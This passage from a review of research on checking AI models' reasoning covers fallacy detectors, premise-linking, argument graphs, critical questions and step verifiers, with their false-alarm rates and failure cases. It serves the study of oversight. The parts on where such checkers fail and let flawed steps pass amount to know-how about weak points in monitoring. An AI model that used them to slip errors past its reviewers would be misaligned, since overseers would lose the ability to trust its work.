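The false-positive rates mean little if the arguments Gemini wrote to be valid are subtly fallacious, so three undergraduate volunteers judged 72 of the matched arguments. A majority found 67 (93 percent) valid. ModernBERT flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments they confirmed as valid (57 percent), so mistakes in construction account for very little of the original 58.9 percent false-positive rate. A separate panel confirmed only 31 of 40 wrong-scheme arguments as valid. Some of the flags on that set were therefore correct, so the 93.5 percent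 flagged there isn't a false-positive rate.

The volunteers saw each argument with its scheme and critical question. They could judge whether a survey would be enough to support the conclusion, but Singh and colleagues describe no check that the survey exists. Gemini was told to include concrete facts and reported statements, so it may have invented some of them. A sceptical reader could reasonably withhold judgement on such an argument, but the classifier cannot look anything up and probably flagged it for other reasons.

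Comments that people wrote before the study give a small independent check. The audit sample and the hand-picked candidates together contain 13 confirmed sound arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy. ModernBERT flagged 7 of these, compared with 21 of 110 arguments with other patterns and 5 of 85 items that weren't arguments. One flagged comment cited the scientific consensus on climate change, and the classifier labelled it an appeal to majority. With only 13 sound arguments of this kind, the true rate at which ModernBERT flags them could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 77 percent.

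### How much depends on the prompt

Prompted models showed a weaker effect. Sonnet 5 flagged 38 percent of the matched arguments, compared with ModernBERT's 59 percent, and Qwen flagged them no more often than CoCoLoFa's own sound comments. All three models still had a clear type-specific gap. Singh and colleagues suggest that the effect fades as models become more capable, but the evidence is thin because it comes from comparing two Claude models, and Qwen had the smallest gap of all. The models also had to answer with only a label and with reasoning mode off, which is an unlikely way to run a tool for checking difficult work.

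The raw comparison reversed when the prompt only asked whether the argument committed a fallacy. Sonnet 5 then flagged matched arguments 7.7 points less often than CoCoLoFa's own sound comments, Qwen 25.6 points and Haiku 33.2 points. According to Singh and colleagues, a model that must choose from eight named fallacies tends not to flag a comment that fits none of them, which keeps the flag rate on ordinary comments low. Another explanation is that some of the extra flags were right, since a comment in CoCoLoFa's "none" class may commit a fallacy outside its eight types.

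The jump from 16.6 to 58.9 percent therefore doesn't hold for fallacy detectors in general. The type-specific gap varies less across models, but it can't be calculated from yes-or-no answers, so it couldn't be checked with the test that reversed the raw rates. A judge mainly needs the yes-or-no answer, and these three models showed no special weakness for look-alikes when giving one.

An earlier paper by the same lead author, *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), found that wording can matter even more. It tested two Llama models on 150 fallacious and 150 sound arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60 percent of the sound arguments contained phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore". The table gives the share of sound arguments that each model flagged.

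| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "valid" or "fallacy", each briefly defined | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| Four worked examples | 20.7% | 34.0% |
| "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" | 54.0% | 74.0% |

Recall was at least 98 percent in every case, so the plain question caught almost no additional fallacies, though it produced many more false alarms. The best prompt was a few lines long and defined a valid argument as logically sound reasoning. That definition may have been enough to stop the models from treating the question as a hint that something was wrong. The larger model did worse than the smaller one with all three prompts.

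Singh argues that this makes prompted models unreliable, because ordinary users phrase their questions unpredictably. Unpredictable phrasing matters less for oversight, where a developer can write one prompt and test it. The developer would still need to test it on realistic examples of sound arguments, since all of these prompts look excellent if one measures only recall.

Singh's remedy was to fine-tune a classifier on pairs of valid and fallacious arguments. GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs, and the two arguments in each were meant to differ as little as possible except in their logic. Adding the pairs to CoCoLoFa's training data cut the false-positive rate on the Reddit arguments from 64 to 26.7 percent and raised recall from 84 to 95 percent. F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test set rose only from 86.2 to 86.6 percent, so that benchmark alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

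It is less clear that the classifier learned to assess reasoning. In one training pair, someone who hasn't eaten for 12 hours is "probably hungry" in the valid version and "must be a terrible guitar player" in the fallacious one. A model can separate the two by topic, because guitars have nothing to do with food. The result also comes from a single training run, and the researchers found the test arguments by keyword search and lightly paraphrased them. The classifier still flagged some legitimate concerns about who funded a study as personal attacks.

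### A competition with look-alike arguments

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), part of a yearly series of competitions on argumentation, uses the Reddit corpus from Sahai and colleagues. The organisers chose every sound example because it resembled a particular fallacy. This makes the competition a better test than most benchmarks, though the sound arguments aren't rewritten counterparts of particular fallacies.

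The organisers supplied each comment in two rewritten versions. The base version includes enough of the surrounding thread for the comment to make sense on its own. In Touché's official results, the best system on this text reached a macro-F1 of 0.807. It caught 78 percent of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the sound arguments as fallacious. The organisers' simple language-model baseline wrongly flagged 77 percent of the sound arguments.

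Scores on the "enhanced" version were far higher, with a best macro-F1 of 0.957, but Claude Opus 4.6 had written that text using the correct labels. According to Touché's guidelines for participants, if a comment contained a fallacy, the rewrite made the faulty reasoning "more explicit and central". The correct labels had therefore leaked into the text the systems had to classify, in both the training and test sets.

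The organisers' example is a commenter who has given up on Hondas after a friend's car died and their own needed two transmission repairs. In the base version, the commenter complains that every Honda they've been around has been a headache. The enhanced version adds that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs" and that every Honda ever made is the same. The base version was already a hasty generalisation, but the enhanced version makes the fallacy almost explicit.

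This probably explains why very crude methods did so well. A classifier that weighs only word frequencies and ignores word order scored 0.884 on the enhanced text, higher than every system that worked from the base text. One team's RoBERTa model scored 0.737 on the base text and 0.927 on the enhanced text.

Touché discloses that the rewriting used the labels, and it ranks the two versions separately. The 0.957 result is not evidence that detectors can now separate fallacies from look-alikes. A judge reviewing a model's reasoning has only the equivalent of the base text, because producing the enhanced version requires already knowing which arguments are flawed.

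Singh and colleagues also ran their CoCoLoFa-trained classifier on the competition's sound arguments. It flagged 26.2 percent of the base versions and 36.6 percent of the enhanced ones. It also flagged 16.3 percent of the ordinary "none" items from Reddit and 42.9 percent of the matched Reddit arguments. Arguments chosen because they resemble a fallacy are thus a harder test than ordinary "none" items, but an easier one than arguments written to match a fallacy's scheme.

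### What false alarms cost when flaws are rare

Because precision falls when flaws are rare, even the lower false-positive rates become a serious problem. If p is the share of arguments that are flawed, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 arguments, 50 of them flawed, using a detector that catches 80 percent of the flawed ones, or 40. The number of false alarms among the 950 sound arguments depends on the false-alarm rate, f. The table uses ModernBERT's two rates from the CoCoLoFa tests.

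| False-positive rate | Flaws caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% (CoCoLoFa's own sound class) | 40 | 158 | 20% |
| 58.9% (matched arguments) | 40 | 560 | 7% |

Picking arguments at random would give a precision of 5 percent, so at the higher rate a flag is hardly informative. The judge would have to reread 600 arguments to find 40 flaws, and would still miss 10. Half the flags would be right only if the false-positive rate were about 4 percent, which is lower than any rate in the Scheme Foils tests. The best system on Touché's base text would also have a precision of about 20 percent here, even though its data included look-alikes.

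This calculation is illustrative and does not predict how a deployed detector would perform. Both rates come from one small classifier reading news comments or imitations of them, and Singh and colleagues warn against treating rates on constructed arguments as estimates of performance in use. The 7 percent figure also depends on every sound argument sharing a scheme with one of the eight fallacies. If only a quarter did, and the classifier treated the rest like ordinary comments, precision would be about 13 percent. Nobody has measured this share in the reasoning of a capable model.

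The assumed recall may also be optimistic, because some of the 50 flaws could be technical errors rather than the kinds of fallacies the detector covers.

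## Applying argument structure and critical questions to a model's steps

A fallacy detector looks for errors on a fixed list. Argument graphs and critical questions can be used without such a list, and researchers have adapted both to the reasoning steps that models write.

### Linking each step to its premises

Most steps in a solution to a mathematics problem use only a few of the earlier steps. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, use this to reduce how much a checker has to read. A language model lists the earlier steps that each step relies on, and a checker then tests the step against those premises alone.

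The premises P<sub>i</sub> of a step s<sub>i</sub> are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. If F(s | P) = 1 means that a checker can verify step s from the set P, the definition is

F(s<sub>i</sub> | P<sub>i</sub>) = 1, and F(s<sub>i</sub> | P<sub>i</sub> without s<sub>j</sub>) = 0 for every s<sub>j</sub> in P<sub>i</sub>

Suppose a club buys 8 tickets at $15 each and 6 meals at $12 each, with a 10 percent booking fee on the tickets. A model works out the bill in five steps:

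| Step | What the model writes | Relies on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tickets cost 8 × 15 = 120 | The problem | Correct |
| 2 | The meals cost 6 × 12 = 74 | The problem | Wrong |
| 3 | The booking fee is 10% of 120, or 12 | Step 1 | Correct |
| 4 | Tickets and meals cost 120 + 74 = 194 | Steps 1 and 2 | Inherits the error |
| 5 | The bill is 194 + 12 = 206 | Steps 3 and 4 | Inherits the error |

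The meals cost $72, so the bill should be $204. Step 3 comes after the mistake in step 2 but doesn't depend on it. Step 4 adds its two numbers correctly, but one of them is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call the mistake in step 2 a native error and the ones in steps 4 and 5 accumulation errors. A judge who can tell the two kinds apart needs to correct step 2 and recalculate steps 4 and 5. Earlier work mostly discarded everything after the first mistake, which here would include step 3.

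The checker examines the step alone for arithmetic mistakes, then checks whether it conflicts with its premises. A program follows the links and marks any otherwise correct step that has a faulty premise.

If the model misses the link from step 2 to step 4, steps 4 and 5 will pass. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore care most about recall, and argue that an extra premise does no harm because the checker can still verify the step. That is true of the check itself, but in the tracing that follows, an extra link from step 2 to step 3 would mark step 3 as spoiled.

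### How much premise linking helps

To test the method, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from four mathematics datasets, including GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). From each dataset they took 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels.

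GPT-4o found premises with an F1 of 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.78 on MATH, far above the scores for finding links in student essays. The task is easier because the steps are already separate, links run only backwards, and a reused number often reveals a link. Precision on MATH was only 0.69, so about three in ten of the links GPT-4o found were extra. Asking about each pair of steps separately worked less well, partly because models then counted indirect dependencies, such as when step 5 depends on step 1 only through an intermediate step.

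Checking steps against their premises raised GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying steps from 69 to 80 percent on GSM8K and from 67 to 76 percent on MATH. Most of the larger models gained similar amounts. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH fell from 60 to 55 percent because it began rejecting steps in solutions that had reached the right answer.

The next table covers only the GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. It shows the percentage of each kind of step that the checker classified correctly.

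| Checker | What it reads | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole solution so far | 96 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Premises it found | 94 | 55 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole solution so far | 97 | 61 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises it found | 89 | 75 | 58 |

Most of the gain is on inherited errors, which the program traces through the links. The gain is smaller on native errors, which are the ones a judge most needs to find, and part of it may come from the prompts rather than the use of premises. The ordinary checker used one prompt for every kind of error, while the new method used separate prompts for arithmetic and logic, which gave it two chances to flag an error.

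The extra objections lower precision when errors are rare. If one step in 50 contained a native error, Llama 70B's precision at these rates would fall from about 28 percent with the whole solution to about 12 percent with premises only. GPT-4o's would fall from about 19 to 16 percent. These figures are rough because the rates come from solutions that were already wrong, but they show that a method with higher average accuracy can still produce less useful flags.

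Planted errors were also easier to find than real ones. With premises, GPT-4o classified 87 percent of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but only 65 percent in solutions where Llama had made its own mistakes. Testing a checker only on planted errors will therefore overstate how well it finds real ones.

### Graphs of long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they try an approach, express doubt about it, check it and sometimes abandon it. Support and attack links between claims don't describe this well. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into pieces no longer than a sentence and gives each piece one of eight roles, such as planning, reasoning, assumption or reflection. Fourteen kinds of link connect the pieces, including "infer", "verify", "backtrack" and "attack".

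Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces, two working independently on each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 for roles and 0.92 for links, much higher than the published figures for fallacies. The annotators had designed the scheme themselves and received the text already divided, so outsiders would probably agree less. Still, people seem to agree more easily on what a step does than on which fallacy it contains.

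The team then used Gemini models to annotate 1,260 traces from five models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate questions. Another Gemini model judged whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was valid. In the three reasoning models, wrong steps usually did no damage:

| What happened to the wrong step | Share of wrong steps |
|---|---|
| The final answer didn't depend on it | 79.6% |
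| The final answer depended on it but was correct | 6.0% |
| The final answer depended on it and was wrong | 14.4% |

A tool that flagged every wrong step would mostly send the judge to abandoned attempts. If it flagged only the wrong steps that the answer depends on, about 71 percent of its correct flags (14.4 out of 20.4) would point to an error that led to a wrong answer, up from 14 percent. This improvement is probably the best practical reason to build the graph.

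The saving depends on correct links. On the hand-annotated traces, the best model's F1 for finding and naming links was 0.65. A single missed link can make a harmful error look unused, so the 79.6 percent may be too high. The researchers also corrected 30 automatic annotations by hand, and the originals scored an F1 of 0.87 against the corrected versions. That score may also be too high, because people who edit a model's output tend to leave borderline choices alone.

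Lee and colleagues also found that models often correct their own mistakes within a few steps. When a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one, 84 percent of the corrections were valid, compared with 64 percent of the original steps. Steps that the model later endorsed were correct 78 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for steps it later rejected. A judge could use the model's later remarks to decide which steps to check first, though a rejection does not reliably mean that a step is wrong.

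Some false steps are deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes something false to refute it. A tool that checks each step in isolation would flag the assumption, but an argument graph marks it as an assumption that a later step attacks.

Other groups build their graphs differently. *Graph of Verification* (2025) checks a solution block by block, in order of dependency. *LCoT-GV* (2026) links steps with small models trained to recognise entailment, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 Pro to extract a minimal set of premises for each step. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) reports that most traces are linear with occasional branches, which rarely merge. In a purely linear stretch, an error carries into every later step, so the graph adds little to reading the steps in order. All of these graphs describe what the model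 wrote, and *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) states that its graph does not represent hidden reasoning.

A false statement with no earlier premises needs a different check. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that combines the premise-linking method with a web search for factual claims. In one example, a model says that the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, but the premise is false because Hubble was launched in 1990. Checking the premise links alone can't catch this error.

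ReasonDiag tests the logic of each step by translating the step into formulas for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas is consistent. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had found that most models of the time were much worse at formal fallacies than informal ones, so it made sense to give this part to a program. But a model still writes the translation, so a pass shows only that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises, as with the Lean proofs that Huang and colleagues generated.

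The tool also flags a claim as a factual error when its sources conflict or when it finds no sources, and leaves the user to identify the false alarms. Specialist claims could produce many false alarms because few web pages discuss them. Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 users and concluded that the display helped them find errors and their causes.

### Generating critical questions

In 2025 the ArgMining workshop, the main annual meeting on argument mining, ran a competition to generate critical questions. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, in which 13 teams were given short passages from debates and online discussions and asked for three questions about each. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. The data came from *Benchmarking Critical Questions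 Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), for which people labeled about 5,000 questions.

On 34 test passages, the winning system produced 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6 percent), compared with 54 (52.9 percent) for the better baseline. The winner used GPT-4o and the baseline was a much smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the method. Several teams found that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt.

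The evidence on argumentation schemes is mixed. Three of the four best teams used them, while two other teams tried them but dropped them because they helped too little. According to *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the winning team's prompts included the definitions of the schemes in each passage and templates for their critical questions. The team had noticed that schemes made the questions better but more alike, so it used them for only half of its eight candidate questions, then used a second prompt to select the best three.

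The task is quite different from checking a model's work. The systems lost track of the speaker's position in a passage on the law of housing loans, which made it one of the six hardest in the test set even though its argument was clear and complete. The competition also didn't require anyone to answer the questions. Because one can ask a useful question about a sound argument, a system can score highly by raising relevant doubts without being able to find flaws.

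### Answering them

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, automate the answers as well. A classifier identifies the argument's scheme, which determines the critical questions, and a second model answers each question yes or no. A bad answer marks the argument as suspect and shows why.

OpenAI's models used templates to write the arguments for the corpus, covering 20 schemes, and experts discarded the arguments that didn't fit. The experts then answered 4,687 critical questions about some of the arguments. They agreed moderately on the answers, with a kappa of 0.42.

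| Stage | Test | System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify one of 20 schemes | Template arguments | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 99.2 |
| Identify one of 20 schemes | Real dialogue | The same model | 1.0 |
| Identify one of 8 groups of schemes | Real dialogue | RoBERTa also tuned on dialogue | 44.8 |
| Answer the questions | Template arguments | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 70.7 |
| Answer the questions | Template arguments, with evidence | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 73.9 |
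| Answer the questions | Template arguments, with evidence | GPT-4 | 62.5 |

The near-perfect score on templates dropped sharply on arguments from broadcast debates, mostly because speakers leave premises out. A mistake at this stage is serious because it leads to the wrong critical questions. A model's reasoning is usually more complete than spoken debate but doesn't follow Walton's templates, so performance on it would probably be somewhere in between.

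The language models also tended to accept weak arguments. They answered yes to 53 percent of the questions that the experts had answered with no. Even the fine-tuned model was wrong more often than right on some questions, including whether two cases in an analogy differ in a way that weakens it. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence attribute this mainly to missing background information. In their experiment, the annotators supplied the evidence that helped, but a real tool would have to find it.

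### A model that questions its own plan

In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) use the same eight questions for every argument instead of classifying it by scheme. The model first writes a plan that divides its reasoning into premises and conclusions, without giving an answer. It then answers questions about the plan, such as whether accepted facts support the premises and whether the conclusion follows. If at least seven of the eight answers are positive, the model follows the plan and replies. Otherwise it starts again. After five failed attempts, five positive answers are enough, and after ten, the model uses its latest plan regardless.

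One of the questions is whether the reasoning avoids fallacies or logical errors. A plan needs only seven positive answers to pass, so it can pass even when the model's answer to this question is negative.

The researchers tried this with five models on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. Average scores rose by about 5 percent over both the plain model and a prompt to think step by step. The gains are small in absolute terms, and one extra point on one of the 20 answers moves an average by 0.05. GPT-4o also graded its own answers, and the researchers sometimes prompted it to reconsider a grade that had penalised a long answer. All five models are now old, and current ones are trained much more to check their work before replying.

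### Verifiers trained on labelled steps

Process reward models also check reasoning step by step, but use neither schemes nor critical questions. During training, the verifier reads a problem and a solution up to step t, and outputs a probability p<sub>t</sub> that the step is correct. Someone has labelled the step y<sub>t</sub> = 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the verifier to reduce

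loss = −Σ [y<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>t</sub> + (1 − y<sub>t</sub>) log(1 − p<sub>t</sub>)]

This loss penalizes confident mistakes. If the verifier gives a wrong step a 0.9 probability of being correct, the loss increases by 2.30, compared with only 0.22 for a probability of 0.2. Over many examples, the verifier learns what wrong steps tend to look like.

Developers often score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities the verifier gives its steps. For the five steps of the club's bill, probabilities of 0.98, 0.10, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.60 would give a score of about 0.03. Developers use such scores to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model in training.

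Human labels are expensive, so some developers generate labels automatically. They have a model finish the solution many times from a given step, and score the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. This measures whether the model can still succeed from that step, not whether the step is valid. If the model often notices and repairs a mistake, the incorrect step would still get a high score.

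Multiplying step scores has a related weakness in long traces, because a wrong step that the model later abandons lowers the overall score as much as one that makes the final answer wrong. For this reason, Lee and colleagues recommend that step-by-step evaluation also take the trace's structure into account. A trained verifier can therefore judge each step, while premise links show which steps the answer depends on.

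The labels mark a false theorem, a slip in arithmetic and a hasty generalisation all as wrong, without naming a fallacy type, so the verifier can learn to recognise errors that no fallacy list describes. But it needs labelled steps from the kind of work it will check, and it gives the judge a score with no explanation.

### Fallacy labels on a model's own reasoning

A few studies do apply fallacy labels to what models write. For *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), human evaluators read failed proofs of olympiad-level problems by models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. They sorted the errors into types:

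- proof by example, which treats a few cases as if they proved a general claim
- begging the question
- proposing an idea without proving it
- inventing theorems or facts
- mistakes in calculation

Proof by example is a mathematical form of hasty generalisation, and begging the question is on every traditional list of fallacies. Inventing theorems and miscalculating, however, are technical errors. The evaluators knew enough mathematics to see that each proof failed without help from the labels, which only summarised what they had found.

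In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had six models diagnose simulated faults in cloud software, and used another model to label 16 kinds of reasoning failure in the traces. Only one of the 16 kinds covers logical fallacies, such as affirming the consequent and hasty generalisation. They report that some of the 16 predict whether the final diagnosis is right, which is useful for monitoring but provides little information about fallacies in particular.

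Other researchers propose having models check their own reasoning for fallacies. *Pramana* (2026) trains a model to look for five types of fallacy from Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic, and correct any it finds. One type includes concluding that it must have rained because the ground is wet, when a sprinkler could have wet it. *Follow My Lead* (2025) breaks fallacy definitions into yes-or-no checks and suggests that models could use these checks to revise their own work.

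None of these studies was designed to measure whether naming a fallacy helps a judge catch an error that the judge would miss if asked only "is this step right?"

### Structure, questions or labels

Castagna and colleagues tested two of their models with the plan of premises and conclusions but without the eight questions, which partly separates the effect of the structure from that of the questions.

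| Model | Task | Plain model | Plan only | Plan and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reasoning | 8.05 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mathematics | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B | Reasoning | 6.75 | 6.85 | 7.30 |
| Nemotron 51B | Mathematics | 8.75 | 9.00 | 9.15 |

The plan accounts for 0.90 of the 1.90 points gained across the four rows. Castagna and colleagues credit the rest to the critical questions, but removing the questions also removed the retries. A model that can write up to ten plans has more chances to produce a good one, and they saw no answers that the plain model could not have given. The questions may have worked mainly as a filter, and simply asking "is this plan correct?" might have worked as well.

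Argument structure has the best evidence of the three. It traces inherited errors and can separate the mistakes behind an answer from those the model abandoned. It helps much less with finding the original mistake. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference premises in place of its own, it still caught only 60 percent of the native errors in failed solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even with perfect links between steps, finding the rest would have required a better checker.

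The argument about bounded sequences has the same problem. Premise linking would show that its conclusion depends on the claim that every bounded sequence converges, and a judge using critical questions would ask whether that claim is an established result. Both methods direct the judge to the right sentence, but someone still has to know that the claim is false. A fallacy label helps less because no standard label fits.

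## Technical errors that no fallacy label describes

Technical errors in real model output are often harder to see than the false claim about bounded sequences. Three examples, from a proof, a clinical argument and an explanation of a computer program, show how much an argument map or a fallacy label helps a judge who doesn't know the subject.

### A limit moved inside a sum

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, gave 200 proof problems to ten reasoning models. One problem concerns the equation cos x = sx, where s is a small positive number. The equation has a finite list of positive solutions, X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and so on up to X<sub>N</sub>, and the list grows longer as s shrinks. The models had to prove that as s approaches zero,

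1/(X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub>) + 1/(X<sub>2</sub>X<sub>3</sub>) + … + 1/(X<sub>N−1</sub>X<sub>N</sub>) → 2/π²

DeepSeek-R1's proof has this structure:

| | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X<sub>k</sub> approaches (2k − 1)π/2 | The points where cos x is zero |
| 2 | Term k of the sum approaches 4/((4k² − 1)π²) | Statement 1 |
| 3 | The limit of the sum is the sum of the limits | Nothing |
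| 4 | The limits in statement 2 add up to 2/π² | Algebra |
| 5 | The sum approaches 2/π² | Statements 2, 3 and 4 together |

The conclusion depends on statement 3, which appears nowhere in the proof and isn't true in general. For example, if n terms each equal 1/n, every term approaches zero as n grows, but the sum is always 1. DeepSeek-R1's proof also has a growing number of terms, each of which approaches a limit.

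Two more lines would repair the proof. For every s, each solution after the first satisfies X<sub>k</sub> > (2k − 3)π/2, so for k ≥ 2, term k is smaller than 4/((2k − 3)(2k − 1)π²). These bounds have a finite sum, so a standard theorem allows the swap.

The nearest traditional label is the fallacy of composition, inferring that what holds for each part holds for the whole. But the label fits correct proofs just as well, because the same step is always valid with a fixed number of terms. To see the error, a judge has to know that the swap needs a condition when the number of terms grows without limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge model in the study, accurately called the flaw a "hidden assumption", but only someone who knows the condition would notice that the proof assumes it.

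### A clinical argument that overlooks a threshold

The second example comes from the extended version of *FindTheFlaws*, in which Recchia and colleagues reproduce a medical exam question and GPT-4's answer. A woman has had a blood clot in her leg that spread to her lungs, and she takes long-term medication to prevent another. The question lists seven laboratory results from a later visit and asks which clotting factor becomes active first in the pathway that her treatment targets. GPT-4 chose factor X, reasoning roughly as follows:

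1. The patient needs long-term treatment against clotting.
2. The options include warfarin-type drugs and drugs that block activated factor X directly.
3. Doctors commonly use the factor X drugs for clots like hers.
4. Factor X has a critical role in both pathways that lead to clotting.
5. The answer is therefore factor X.

The first four statements support the fifth, and nothing in the map looks wrong. The problem is that GPT-4 left out the patient's prothrombin time, a measure of how long her blood takes to clot. It is 23 seconds. A normal value is roughly 11 to 15 seconds, but the question doesn't give that range. The reviewing clinician took the raised value as a sign that the treatment acts on the extrinsic pathway, which starts with factor VII.

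Cherry-picking is the closest label. A tool could give a useful hint by reporting that the argument uses none of the seven results, and a judge with enough time could look up all seven normal ranges. The judge would still have to know which pathway each clotting test measures. Even the clinician's inference isn't certain, because rivaroxaban, one of the drugs that block activated factor X, can also lengthen the prothrombin time.

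### An explanation of code that overlooks a tie

The third example, also from *FindTheFlaws*, concerns a program that should read the heights of ten mountains and print the three greatest in descending order. GPT-4's explanation of why the program works can be mapped like this:

| | Statement | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program reads ten heights and sorts them, greatest first | Supports 4 |
| 2 | It goes through the first three, skipping any height equal to the one before | Could attack 4 |
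| 3 | The skipping is unnecessary but does no harm | Cancels the attack from 2 |
| 4 | The program solves the problem | Conclusion |

If the three greatest heights are 900, 900 and 800 metres, the program prints only 900 and 800, so Statement 3 is false. A fallacy detector might label the statement as evading the burden of proof, since GPT-4 gave no reason for it.

The map helps here by showing that the conclusion depends on an unsupported statement. The obvious critical question is what happens when two mountains have the same height. A judge who knows little about programming can answer it by running the program, provided the judge reads the task as asking for both tied mountains.

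### Can the judge answer the question?

These cases suggest a general argument that critical questions don't help a judge check technical claims. Answering such a question requires knowing a fact about the subject, such as when a limit can move inside a sum. A judge who knows the fact could have found the error without the question, and one who doesn't know it can't answer the question.

Neither half of this argument is quite right. A well-aimed question can remind an expert to check something they know but have overlooked. A judge who lacks a fact can sometimes find it with little effort once the question is precise enough, as with the mountain program. The argument is strongest when the answer is hard to find or recognise.

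Looking things up often helps less than people expect. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, but individual clinicians agreed with the answer key only 51 to 59 percent of the time. The questions were unusually hard, because Recchia and colleagues had mostly chosen ones that GPT-4 got wrong and had excluded any whose answer appeared on the first page of a Google search. Some of the key's answers may also be wrong. But the clinicians were qualified and had ample time, and a judge without medical training would presumably do worse.

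Experiments on writing proofs support the same conclusion. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) compared two aids, general instructions to reason step by step and lemmas (intermediate results) that experts had written for the task. The instructions reduced logical errors somewhat but led the models to invent more facts. The lemmas sharply reduced both problems.

Guo and colleagues tried something closer to a fallacy checklist. They told three models to review their steps for logical errors, justify everything rigorously, or do both.

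| Model | No reminder | Review steps | Justify everything | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The table gives the share of problems each model proved correctly. The changes are small and go in both directions, and one percentage point is only two problems. But these models were checking their own work, and a judge reading someone else's proof might benefit more from the same reminders.

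### Errors that structure can reveal

The best reply to the argument is that some technical errors are also ordinary fallacies. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples from solutions to olympiad problems. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, which is an unproved generalisation. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Human experts caught both errors, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model used as a verifier, accepted both steps.

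A tool that attached the question "Does this cover all cases?" to every general claim could have directed a judge to the right step both times. The first error is then easy to confirm, because the proof checks only one point. The second is harder to confirm, because Claude Sonnet 4 had written a number as a whole part plus a fraction and missed the case where the whole part is even and the fraction is less than a third. An argument map can list the cases in a proof, but a judge needs some mathematics to tell whether the list is complete.

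A structural check can miss circular reasoning when the conclusion reappears among the premises in different words. Guo and colleagues asked one model to prove that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. It argued that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. Geometry textbooks usually derive that fact from the statement about triangles, so the judge model marked the proof as circular. A program that compared the wording of the two statements would probably miss the circularity, and a reader has to know which statement textbooks prove first to spot it.

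A structural label can also lead a reader to check a part of the proof that is correct. Another problem in the same study involves two continuous functions, f and g, that take values between 0 and 1, where f never decreases. DeepSeek-R1 treated the cases g(x) ≤ x and g(x) > x separately at each point, which covers every possibility. The judge model called this division incomplete because g might be above x in some places and below it in others. The real mistake is in the second case, where DeepSeek-R1 asserted that f(x) + g(x) is at least 1, which is false if f(x) is 0 and g(x) is one half. The judge model also objected to this step, but only because it dealt with a special situation.

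### How *FindTheFlaws* collected its errors

Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* so that researchers could test whether a judge who rejects a solution has found its actual error. It consists of five datasets:

| Dataset | Reliable items | Where the errors came from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | 190 of 190 solutions | GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution | The researchers |
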